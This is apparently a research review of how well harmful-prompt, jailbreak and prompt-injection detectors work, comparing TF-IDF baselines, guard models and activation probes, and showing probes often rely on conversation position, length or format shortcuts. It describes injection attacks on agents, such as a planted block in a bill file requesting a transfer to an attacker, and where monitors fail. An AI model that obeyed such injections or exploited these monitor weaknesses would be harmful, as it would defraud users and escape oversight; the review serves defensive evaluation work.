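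Abusaqer and colleagues did not test guard models. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared the guard model Llama Guard 3 with a TF-IDF classifier on prompts sent to chat models. They trained the TF-IDF classifier on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. On 600 new prompts from the same sources, it had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, while Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 1.000 without any training on those sources.

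They then used 2,248 prompts whose wording pointed the wrong way, such as harmful requests framed as legitimate research and harmless ones with a violent word added. They set each threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the chat model itself refused, typically 4.5%. These are medians over 15 chat models:

| Method | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.75 | 23.9% |
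| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The chat model's own refusals | n/a | 32.1% |

Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that a small language model produces to represent a text's meaning. They did about as well as the probe, which needs the activations of a much larger model. Latent Guard is a published detector that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. It ranked prompts less accurately than TF-IDF did, even when both used the same training data.

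Llama Guard 3 caught 16 points more than TF-IDF, a larger gap than any in the hate-speech comparison. Part of the gap arises because the test deliberately makes words misleading. The TF-IDF classifier also counted whole words and word pairs, and some of the rewordings were misspellings and slang, so character n-grams might have narrowed the gap.

*GLiGuard* (2026) suggests that a guard model doesn't need to be large. Its 300-million-parameter classifier came within 1.7 F1 points of the best guard model on prompts, although the models it was compared with were 23 to 90 times larger. The study did not include a word-count classifier, so it cannot show how much of the performance requires a language model.

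Results for prompted language models vary widely with the data. In *Moderating Harm* (2025), GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.863 on 5,080 YouTube comments when given instructions but no examples. The study also lists a score of 0.674 for fine-tuned BERT, but on a different dataset, so the two scores are not directly comparable. On comments from software developers, *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 caught only 20% of the toxic ones, and that models trained for that setting did much better than prompted ones. Current models are considerably stronger than GPT-4.1, but few studies seem to compare them directly with a tuned TF-IDF classifier on moderation data.

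### How keyword filters fail

A keyword filter can flag harmless text that contains a word on its list and miss harmful text that contains none. Adding words to the list reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, built a test for both mistakes. It has 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, each of which tests one ability, and the harmless texts are close copies of hateful ones. They tested two versions of BERT, Google's Perspective and a commercial filter called SiftNinja. The table shows the share of texts that three of these classified correctly:

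| Type of text | Correct label | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]" | Hateful | 88.6% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Insults that use a slur | Hateful | 60.4% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| "[Group] belong in a zoo" | Hateful | 71.4% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | Harmless | 39.5% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| "No [group] deserves to die" | Harmless | 12.8% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
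| Quoting hate speech to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Swearing that targets nobody | Harmless | 99.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

SiftNinja's results look most like those of a short word list. It caught 50% of the insults with slurs and almost none of the hate without them, but it flagged 81.5% of reclaimed slurs. Perspective and BERT recognised much more hate, including hate without slurs, but they usually also flagged statements that said the opposite. They could tell harmless swearing from hateful swearing, so they did more than look for bad words.

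These errors are partly due to training data. BERT correctly classified 20.6% of neutral statements about a group when trained on one dataset and 58.7% when trained on another. HateCheck shows where a keyword filter would struggle and that trained models can share those weaknesses, but it did not test a keyword filter.

Evidence from real posts and newer systems supports this. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words for groups, such as "black", missed implicit hate and flagged people arguing against hate speech. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes both missed hate speech and false flags on live Facebook posts. The linear probes in the previous section also flagged many harmless questions that contained alarming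 words.

Guard models do much better on some tests of this kind. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports an average macro F1 of 0.92 on GPT HateCheck, a machine-written test related to HateCheck, although Google's ShieldGemma scored 0.74. Reclaimed slurs remain difficult. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the groups concerned had judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed, and WildGuard flagged all of these. Always answering "reclaimed" would be about 59% accurate, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, after Chance and Chang added definitions to their instructions.

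These results may underrate guard models. WildGuard is designed for requests to chatbots, and the human judges were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which the text alone may not reveal. Adding an exception for reclaimed slurs to ShieldGemma's policy raised the model's F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, but it did so by lowering the scores of both hateful and reclaimed uses, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

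A test can also reward flagging too much. *SoftHateBench* (2026) contains hostile arguments written without obvious hate terms, and its main measure is the share of these that a classifier flags. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score, so the measure needs a false-alarm rate beside it.

### Judging a chatbot's response

Researchers who test jailbreaks often use a classifier to judge from the model's response whether an attack worked. The keyword baseline is refusal-phrase matching, which counts an attack as a success if the response contains none of the usual refusal phrases. A response can avoid those phrases and still be useless to an attacker, for example if it changes the subject.

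Mishra and colleagues measured how often this happens. In a check of 135 responses to harmful prompts that phrase matching had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded in ways that phrase matching missed. Phrase matching also mistook answers for refusals with one model, OLMoE, which began many helpful answers with "As an AI".

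Such errors can make a new detector look better than it is. One of the study's activation-based detectors caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the chat model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. Part of that gain arose because phrase matching had missed some refusals, which lowered the baseline's score.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six more elaborate judges with human labels on 400 responses. JADES had the highest agreement, at 92.3%. It uses a language model to break each request into smaller questions and score the response on each one. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, agreed on 89.5%. HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier agreed on 88.3%.

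A second set of 330 responses contained no outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them as successful attacks. JADES agreed with the labels on 95.2% of responses and the JailbreakBench judge on 85.5%, less than eight points above the 77.9% from always answering "failed". Mu did not test phrase matching, but because there were no outright refusals to detect, it would count nearly every response as a success and agree with the labels on only about 22%.

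The same team built JADES and the first dataset, and may have based both on the same idea of success. JADES's win on the second dataset is better evidence, because that dataset came from a rival judge's developers.

### When the labels come from a rule

Human labels are expensive, so some studies label responses automatically. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) used automatic labels to test a TF-IDF classifier on the outputs of several small language models. One labeling rule detected refusals, and another detected harmful or instruction-like content. On outputs from distilgpt2, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.702 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.180. The second figure is precision averaged over all detection rates. For random guessing, it would equal the share of successful attacks, probably about 0.08 here.

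The phrases that counted most towards classifying an attack as successful included "start by", "here are" and "you should", and none of the top 50 was about harm. Phrases such as "can not" and "unfortunately" counted against that label. Luo and Gowda conclude that the classifier detects an instructional style rather than harmful intent.

The labels may be another explanation. If a rule marks instruction-like text as a success and refusals as failures, a classifier trained on those labels will learn to detect instructions and refusals. Its score then partly measures how well it reproduces the rule, and a classifier that identified harm more accurately could score lower because its answers would differ from the labels where the rule is wrong.

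It is unclear how much this circularity helped the classifier. Only three of distilgpt2's 16 successful outputs contained one of four common instructional phrases, so the classifier can't have relied on those phrases alone. With so few successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be between about 0.55 and 0.85. People would need to label a sample of the outputs to separate the classifier's skill at detecting harm from its skill at copying the rule.

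Labels from a language model can cause the same problem. In one comparison in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's newer moderation model did best in every category. The paper suggests this is probably because an OpenAI model had also supplied the labels.

### Three probe scores without a simple baseline

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes had F1 scores of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. Khatri and colleagues compare the BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0 scores with published scores for guard models, but they include no classifier based on word counts. They conclude that the safety information in the activations is linearly separable, but their probe is a six-layer neural network, so testing that claim would require a linear probe on the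 same activations.

The WildJailbreak score covers only plain requests, because Khatri and colleagues left out prompts with disguised intent. The most useful baseline would be a TF-IDF classifier tuned on the same roughly 80,000 training prompts. Mishra and colleagues trained a TF-IDF classifier on 4,000 prompts, and it ranked familiar prompts almost perfectly, so a score in the high nineties would not be surprising. A tie would not show whether both methods had learned a shortcut or the task was easy.

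BeaverTails labels whether the answer to a question is harmful. Comparing a TF-IDF classifier trained on the questions alone with one trained on both questions and answers would show how well the question alone predicts the label. A baseline that flags everything is also worth reporting, since its F1 is 67% when half the items are harmful. WildGuard's published score is 84.4%, slightly above the probe's.

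On AEGIS 2.0, the probe beat WildGuard by 1.6 points and Llama Guard 3 by 6.2, but the probe was trained on about 21,000 examples from the same dataset. A fair test would fine-tune a guard model and train a TF-IDF classifier on those same examples. Khatri and colleagues also filled in some missing prompts from a separate collection of posts about suicide. If most of those prompts are labelled unsafe, a classifier could score higher by recognising their source. A TF-IDF classifier's largest weights would show whether the source was easy to recognise.

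## Tests that hide or remove the harmful content

When a simple baseline and an AI safety classifier score about the same on the same text, both may be relying on a shortcut instead of detecting harmful content. To check for this, researchers can hide the content from the baseline and give it only details such as each example's length, source or position in a conversation. They can also remove the harmful content from an attack, leave everything else in place, and see whether the safety classifier still flags the remaining text.

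### Classifiers that never see the content

If every injection in a benchmark arrives in the third message of a conversation, and every harmless example comes from some other message, a rule that flags third messages would get a perfect score without using the content. The score of such a rule shows how much of a benchmark a detector could pass without the content. When the rule's score is less than perfect and a detector scores only slightly higher, the detector's score is not evidence that it uses the content.

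The idea comes from research on language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a word-count classifier that never saw the first sentence was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a similar check for probes, using random labels. A linear probe that identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy also learned a random label for each word with 71.2% accuracy, so a high score can partly reflect memorised words.

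Even small differences in length can help separate harmful from harmless prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.654 for character count alone on a set where harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and harmless ones averaged 73.8. The source of a prompt can matter more. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe on an early layer of a chat model that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.643, but separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866. If the harmful prompts had come from one collection and the harmless ones from the other, the probe would have looked like a good detector of harmful content.

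Some benchmarks are harder to solve without the harmful content. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), a detector given only metadata about an agent's tool calls had an AUROC of 0.64, so a detector would need the content of the calls to do much better.

A high score without the content shows that a detector could pass the benchmark without reading the content, but a particular detector may read it anyway. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on the same inference dataset in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A language model that saw only the second sentence was 70% accurate, and one that saw both was 91% accurate. They then took examples that a simple model had got right and edited the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. The language model that saw both sentences was right on about 73%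 of the edited examples, so it was using the first sentence. A word-count model that also saw both sentences was right on 16%.

To find out what a detector relies on, researchers therefore have to test the detector itself on matched controls, which are harmless items with the same position, length or formatting as an attack. The cleaned prompts that probes flagged in an earlier section, such as "How to make a bread", were matched controls.

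### Seven numbers about a conversation

A linear probe takes little compute, so it can serve as a first filter for the tool outputs an agent reads, flagging suspicious ones for a slower check that takes more compute. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained such probes on eight open models. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and agent instructions that were not in the training data.

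Their probes read the model's activations just before each of the agent's replies. An example counts as an attack if the tool output the agent has just read contains an injection. In this standard evaluation, the harmless examples come from other points in the same kind of attacked conversation, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on. They therefore differ from the attacks in timing and in how much text the agent has just read, as well as in whether that text contains an injection.

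Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested how much those differences matter. They followed the same procedure with six open models, collecting about 23,000 conversations for each. They then fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers that contain nothing about what any text says:

- the step number
- the number of messages so far
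- the number of tool outputs so far
- whether the latest message is a tool output
- the length of the prompt
- the length of the latest tool output
- the total length of all tool outputs

In applications that were in the training data, these numbers had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the model. In new applications, their AUROC was 0.91 to 0.96. The probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. The other three, which are lengths, raised the AUROC further because an injection makes a tool output longer.

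Dong and colleagues found that the gap between a probe's scores on training and held-out data narrowed as they added training examples, and took this as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. They also got an AUROC of 0.965 on data from two other benchmarks. A narrower gap rules out quirks that occur only in the training data, but not a shortcut that also works on held-out data. The seven numbers could be such a shortcut, since they worked almost as well in new applications as in familiar ones. Testing them on the two other benchmarks would show whether a shortcut could also explain the 0.965.

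These cues come from how AgentDojo places its injections, and real attackers may not follow the same pattern. A probe that relies on position could miss attacks placed elsewhere and raise false alarms where injections usually appear.

### Clean twins and harmless look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath next built harmless versions of each attack. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. An attacker has added a block of text to the file that asks for a transfer to the attacker's account. The block is marked as important information, addressed to the model and signed with the user's name. A good detector should flag the file at this point in the conversation, and should also flag a version that contains the attacker's request as plain text, without the rest of the block.

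It should not flag the other three versions. The clean twin comes from a run of the same task without an injection, just after the agent has opened the ordinary bill. The look-alike keeps the block, the greeting and the signature but replaces the request with a harmless notice, such as one saying that a meeting has moved to Friday. The harmless instruction is a plain sentence meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

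The seven numbers did much worse on these comparisons. Their AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 for attacks versus clean twins, which occur at the same point in the conversation but contain less text. It was between 0.59 and 0.65 for attacks versus look-alikes, which are also similar in length to the attacks.

The next table shows the median share of each kind of text, over the six models, that the probes flagged at the default threshold of 0.5. The "matched" columns are for probes that Kale and Vishwanath trained with clean twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples.

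| Text | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe flagged four out of five clean twins, although these contain no injection. It still partly detected the injection, since it ranked attacks above clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, well above the AUROC from the seven numbers. Both attacks and twins usually scored above 0.5, so a higher threshold would have separated them better.

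The look-alike result is harder to interpret. Text inside a bill that addresses the model and is falsely signed in the user's name is suspicious whatever it asks for, and a security team might want to see it. Such text is also rare in ordinary files. False alarms on clean twins are a more serious problem, because nearly everything an agent reads is free of injections.

### Training on matched controls

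The matched probes needed little extra data. For each model, Kale and Vishwanath added roughly 500 each of clean twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to about 20,000 existing examples, plus several hundred other moments from clean runs. They also replaced the original training method with a logistic regression that penalises large coefficients more strongly. Trained this way on only the old data, the probe still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications, so most of the reduction in false alarms came from the new examples.

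Each kind of control mainly fixed the shortcut it matched. Adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left those on twins at 37%. Adding both cut the rates to 16% on twins and 9% on look-alikes. Adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversation helped much less, leaving 45% of twins flagged, so collecting just any harmless text won't fix the problem.

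Earlier research on language inference also used this kind of test. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) swapped part of each input for the same part of another example and checked whether the model changed its answer. Across ten datasets, the degree to which models ignored the swapped part depended mainly on the data, and adding swapped examples to the training data usually made models ignore it less.

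The practical benefit depends on the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many tool outputs each probe would send to the second check in a service where 1% of them contain an attack. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million, and the matched probe 74,000. Since only 10,000 of the million contain attacks, at most about 3% of the standard probe's alerts and 14% of the matched probe's would be correct.

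Raising the threshold, as a sensible company would, shrinks the difference. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, both probes sent about 20,000 per million to the second check in familiar applications. The standard probe flagged 79% of successful attacks (those the agent fell for), and the matched probe flagged 95%. But the new classifier with the old training data flagged 91%, so most of the gain came from a better-fitted classifier rather than from the matched controls. The difference between 91% and 95% was statistically clear for only one of the six models. The new data did help with look-alikes at this threshold, as the matched probe flagged 2% of them, compared with 22% for the standard probe.

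In new applications, the matched probe raised fewer false alarms than the standard probe but also caught fewer attacks. At the default threshold, it flagged 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold using the new application's own harmless traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the matched probe caught 74%, with similar false-alarm rates. Most clean twins score below this stricter threshold and most successful attacks score above it, which hides much of the shortcut's effect.

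The look-alikes also worked best for the format they copied. AgentDojo has several attack formats, but the training look-alikes used only one. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, such as a line beginning with "TODO:", the matched probe wrongly flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. The same classifier trained on the old data flagged 92%. An attacker can invent new formats faster than a team can write look-alikes for them, but missing look-alikes cause false alarms rather than missed attacks.

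### A word-count filter on the same attacks

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a TF-IDF classifier on words and word pairs in the latest tool output, without any information about its position in the conversation. They don't describe a search over the classifier's settings, so it may not be a tuned baseline. Trained on the standard data, it learned shortcuts as well, flagging 81% of look-alikes and 51% of clean twins in familiar applications. It may have flagged the clean twins because attacked runs put an injection in the same files and emails each time, so it learned to associate the ordinary words in them with attacks.

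With the matched data, it flagged only 4% of look-alikes and 8% of clean twins, fewer than the probe. Its other results, again as medians over the six models, were mixed:

| Measure | Probe, familiar applications | TF-IDF, familiar applications | Probe, new applications | TF-IDF, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attacks against clean twins | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| AUROC, plain-text attacks against clean twins | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
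| Successful attacks flagged, threshold from the training applications | 95% | 100% | 82% | 38% |
| Successful attacks flagged, threshold from the tested application | 94% | 96% | 74% | 87% |

In familiar applications, the word-count filter matched or beat the probe on everything except plain-text attacks. These results give a company little reason to prefer the probe if it wants to protect one existing product and has attack examples from it.

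The filter's weakness in new applications was its threshold. It still ranked attacks above clean twins almost perfectly, but both scored much lower than in the training applications. With the old threshold, the filter caught 38% of successful attacks and the probe caught 82%. Resetting the threshold raised the filter's rate to 87%, above the probe's 74%. The reset requires only harmless traffic from the new application, which a company with a running product already has. Before launch, a company doesn't have that traffic and would be safer with the probe.

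The filter's high scores also depend partly on repeated wording. The attacks in most of these tests use the same block of text in every application, including phrases such as "important message", so a word-count classifier trained on that block can recognise it in any application. The plain-text attacks better indicate how the filter would perform against attackers who write their own text. On those attacks in new applications, the filter's AUROC was 0.78 and the probe's was 0.85. AgentDojo also uses the same attacker's bank account or email address throughout an application, which may have helped both detectors in familiar applications.

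Kale and Vishwanath did not test any detectors released by other developers, but *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports results for fifteen of them on clean tool outputs from AgentDojo and from a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 0% and 78.5% of the AgentDojo outputs and up to 93.1% of the customer-service outputs. One of them, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to an output that said only that a password had been updated.

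Formatting caused many of these errors. AgentDojo's outputs are lists of named fields, and removing the field names cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7% while its detection rate stayed at about 74%. PIGuard still detected these attacks poorly after this change, catching only 3.0% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The best of the fifteen, from Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, so its true false-alarm rate on such text is probably below about 1%. It caught 82.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its developer trained it on documents and tool outputs containing planted injections, but not on AgentDojo's attacks, so a released text classifier can avoid flagging clean outputs without training on the benchmark. Nobody has tested it on look-alikes, so it might still react to the format of an attack rather than to the request.

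### Banners with malicious, scrambled or no text

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, ran similar tests on an agent that looks at web pages. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images, to replay 80 recorded browsing sessions from the Mind2Web benchmark, and attacked one step in each session. Some attacks were visible banners on the screenshot, with text such as an order to open the settings page. Others added text to the page's accessibility tree (the written description that screen readers use) or to a tool output. They trained a separate linear probe for each kind of attack and tested it on 20 held-out sessions.

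The banner probe separated attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. To see what it had learned, Li and colleagues replaced the banners with three kinds of harmless banner, keeping the position and colour the same. One had the characters of the attack scrambled into gibberish, one had an ordinary instruction such as a tip about the Help icon, and one had no text. They did not retrain the probe. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

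| Text in the banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of real attacks against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | n/a |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327 to 0.647) |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585 to 0.867) |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970 to 1.000) |

The probe scored banners full of gibberish about as highly as real attacks. It gave empty banners much lower scores, so it was not simply detecting a coloured rectangle. Its AUROC of 0.998 on the original test is therefore little evidence that it can recognise a malicious instruction.

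For the attacks that added text, Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to four numbers: the step's position, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and the difference in length between that prompt and the clean version of the same step. The regression had an AUROC of 1.000 on both kinds of text attack. The probes, which used more than 100,000 numbers from inside the model, had AUROCs of 0.705 on accessibility-tree attacks and 0.771 on tool-output attacks.

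The perfect scores come from the last of the four numbers, which can be calculated only because the experiment ran every step both with and without the attack. The difference is always zero for a clean step, because the prompt is compared with itself, and always positive for an attacked step, because the attack adds text. A rule that flags any difference above zero is therefore right every time. A deployed system has no clean copy of the page to compare with, so it could not calculate this number. Li and colleagues say this and recommend leaving the number out when no paired data exist.

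The probes could not have used that number either, because they saw only one version of each step. So the 1.000 shows that the experiment's design reveals the labels, but it doesn't show what the probes learned. The seven numbers that Kale and Vishwanath used are better evidence of a shortcut, because anyone can calculate all of them from a single live conversation. The four numbers had an AUROC of only 0.614 on the banner attacks, which add almost no text to the prompt.

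A better test of the text probes compared malicious text with harmless text in the same trajectory. The AUROC was 0.355 for the accessibility tree and 0.362 for tool outputs, so both probes usually gave the harmless text the higher score. The malicious and harmless texts matched only approximately in length, and the tool-output result is compatible with chance, but neither result is evidence that either probe detects malicious text.

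The 20 test trajectories are enough to show that the banner probe reacts to gibberish, since its AUROC against clean steps was 0.998 (confidence interval 0.992 to 1.000). When gibberish was paired with a real attack, the attack scored higher in 11 of the 20 pairs, about what chance would give. However, the sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart (confidence interval 0.327 to 0.647).

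The comparison with harmless instructions suggests that the probe may have picked up some meaning. The real attack scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 5,000 tries if either text were equally likely to score higher. However, Li and colleagues wrote only five harmless instructions, so the probe could be reacting to a quirk of those five. They conclude that their results support neither the claim that the probe detects malicious content nor the claim that it ignores content.

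The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals, which reflect only the choice of test trajectories. A different training set or different attack wording might also have changed the results. Li and colleagues designed the harmless banners after seeing the 0.998, so the banner tests were exploratory. Narrowing the interval for scrambled text to about 0.05 on either side would take roughly 200 test trajectories, ten times as many as they had.

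## Tests on datasets the classifier has not seen

Matched controls test for shortcuts a researcher has already thought of. A dataset from a new source can also expose unsuspected shortcuts, because it will lack most of the accidental patterns in the training data.

### Why a random split flatters a classifier

Researchers often train prompt-attack detectors on a pool of public datasets, many of which contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. For example, AdvBench is a list of harmful requests, and the Enron corpus consists of ordinary office emails. A random split puts part of each dataset in the training data and part in the test data. A classifier that learns to recognise Enron emails can then label all of them correctly without having learned anything about attacks.

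In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, studied this problem with 18 datasets. They contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. For most tests, Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one. Of the remaining 17, six contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

Based on the published dataset sizes and proportions of malicious prompts, a rule that uses only each prompt's source dataset could score highly. Giving every prompt its dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time, and using each dataset's share of malicious prompts as the score would give an AUROC of about 0.97. A score in the high nineties on a random split of these data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can detect attacks.

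### The leave-one-dataset-out procedure

A leave-one-dataset-out test takes away the benefit of recognising the source:

1. Set aside every prompt from one dataset.
2. Train the classifier on all the other datasets, and use only those to choose its settings and threshold.
3. Score the prompts in the held-out dataset.
4. Return that dataset to the pool and repeat the process with the next one, until every dataset has had a turn.
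5. Report the result for each dataset as well as an overall figure.

With 17 datasets, this means training 17 classifiers. Each takes minutes to train if it is a logistic regression on stored activations, but training a large guard model 17 times could require too much compute.

AUROC needs both harmful and harmless items, so it cannot be calculated separately for the 11 datasets that have only one kind. Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 classifiers and calculated a single AUROC. But the classifiers may use different scales. One may give a harmless email 0.3 while another gives an attack 0.2, even if each ranks the prompts in its own dataset well. Some of the fall in a pooled AUROC can come from these differences in scale.

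The test is also easier when the training data includes a dataset closely related to the held-out one. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on their harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

### From 0.996 to 0.912

Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four chat models. The random-split scores below come from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

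| Chat model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the smallest model's rounded scores differ by nearly 17. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.910 on held-out datasets, no better than the probe on the 8-billion-parameter version.

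Results vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. It flagged 17.4% of Enron emails and 0.4% of Dolly prompts. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

Recognising datasets with only one kind of prompt cannot explain the whole gap, because accuracy also fell on datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts. On jayavibhav, which is half malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included part of the dataset and 69.1% when it did not. On safeguard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Across five mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, accuracy averaged 12.5 points lower when the dataset was held out of training than in cross-validation. A mixed dataset can also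 contain patterns that predict the label only within that dataset. Datasets may also use different definitions of "malicious", and a classifier cannot learn a definition that appears only in the held-out data.

### Recognising the source

Fomin tested whether activations reveal a prompt's source by training another classifier to name which of 18 datasets the prompt came from. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the main probe's activations, and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, which turns activations into a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero and easier to interpret.

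A probe could therefore use the source as a shortcut, but it may not. The datasets differ in topic and format, and any good representation of text should separate emails from trivia questions. To test this more directly, Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset and retrained the probe. Performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions barely changed it. The directions that identified the dataset apparently also carried useful information about attacks.

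Deleting these directions was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried:

| Remedy | Change on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train features that do not reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each dataset by the inverse of its size | −1.0 |
| Weight each dataset by the inverse square root of its size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
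| Give harmful and harmless prompts equal weight | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set suspected shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None of the seven methods came close to closing the gap. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, and the first gave unstable results, so better versions may exist. All seven reuse the same data in a different way, whereas adding well-chosen harmless examples worked better in the AgentDojo tests, at least for the shortcuts those examples matched.

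The last remedy was to remove features whose weight fell by more than half when one dataset was left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, 14 of the 50 most influential features met this criterion, but removing them changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these particular shortcuts cause the gap.

### Where guard models win

Fomin also compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and the same Llama model prompted to act as a judge. The probe was always tested on held-out datasets. Each cell gives the rival's detection rate and then the probe's at the same false-alarm rate:

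| Attack type | Prompt Guard 2 / probe, 0.4% false alarms | Llama Guard 3 / probe, 3.0% | Judge / probe, 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% / 45.8% | 97.4% / 63.9% | 85.8% / 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% / 20.4% | 28.9% / 55.6% | 60.0% / 62.7% |
| Injections in documents | 37.3% / 20.5% | 27.4% / 60.4% | 7.1% / 64.9% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% / 11.5% | 15.2% / 54.1% | 31.8% / 63.4% |

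Llama Guard did far better than the probe on harmful requests, which Meta trained it to detect. At a fixed threshold of 0.9, the probe had a false-alarm rate of 3.7% and still caught only 64.7% of them, compared with Llama Guard's 97.4%. The probe beat Llama Guard on the other three types, but the probe's training data included other datasets of jailbreaks and injections.

According to the paper's introduction, the probe beats all three rivals on injections in external text at matched false-alarm rates. But in the paper's results, Prompt Guard caught 37.3% of these injections and the probe caught 20.5%. Prompt Guard's perfect score on password extraction may overstate its ability, because every prompt in that category includes the same system message about keeping a password secret. A detector that reacts to that message would flag them all.

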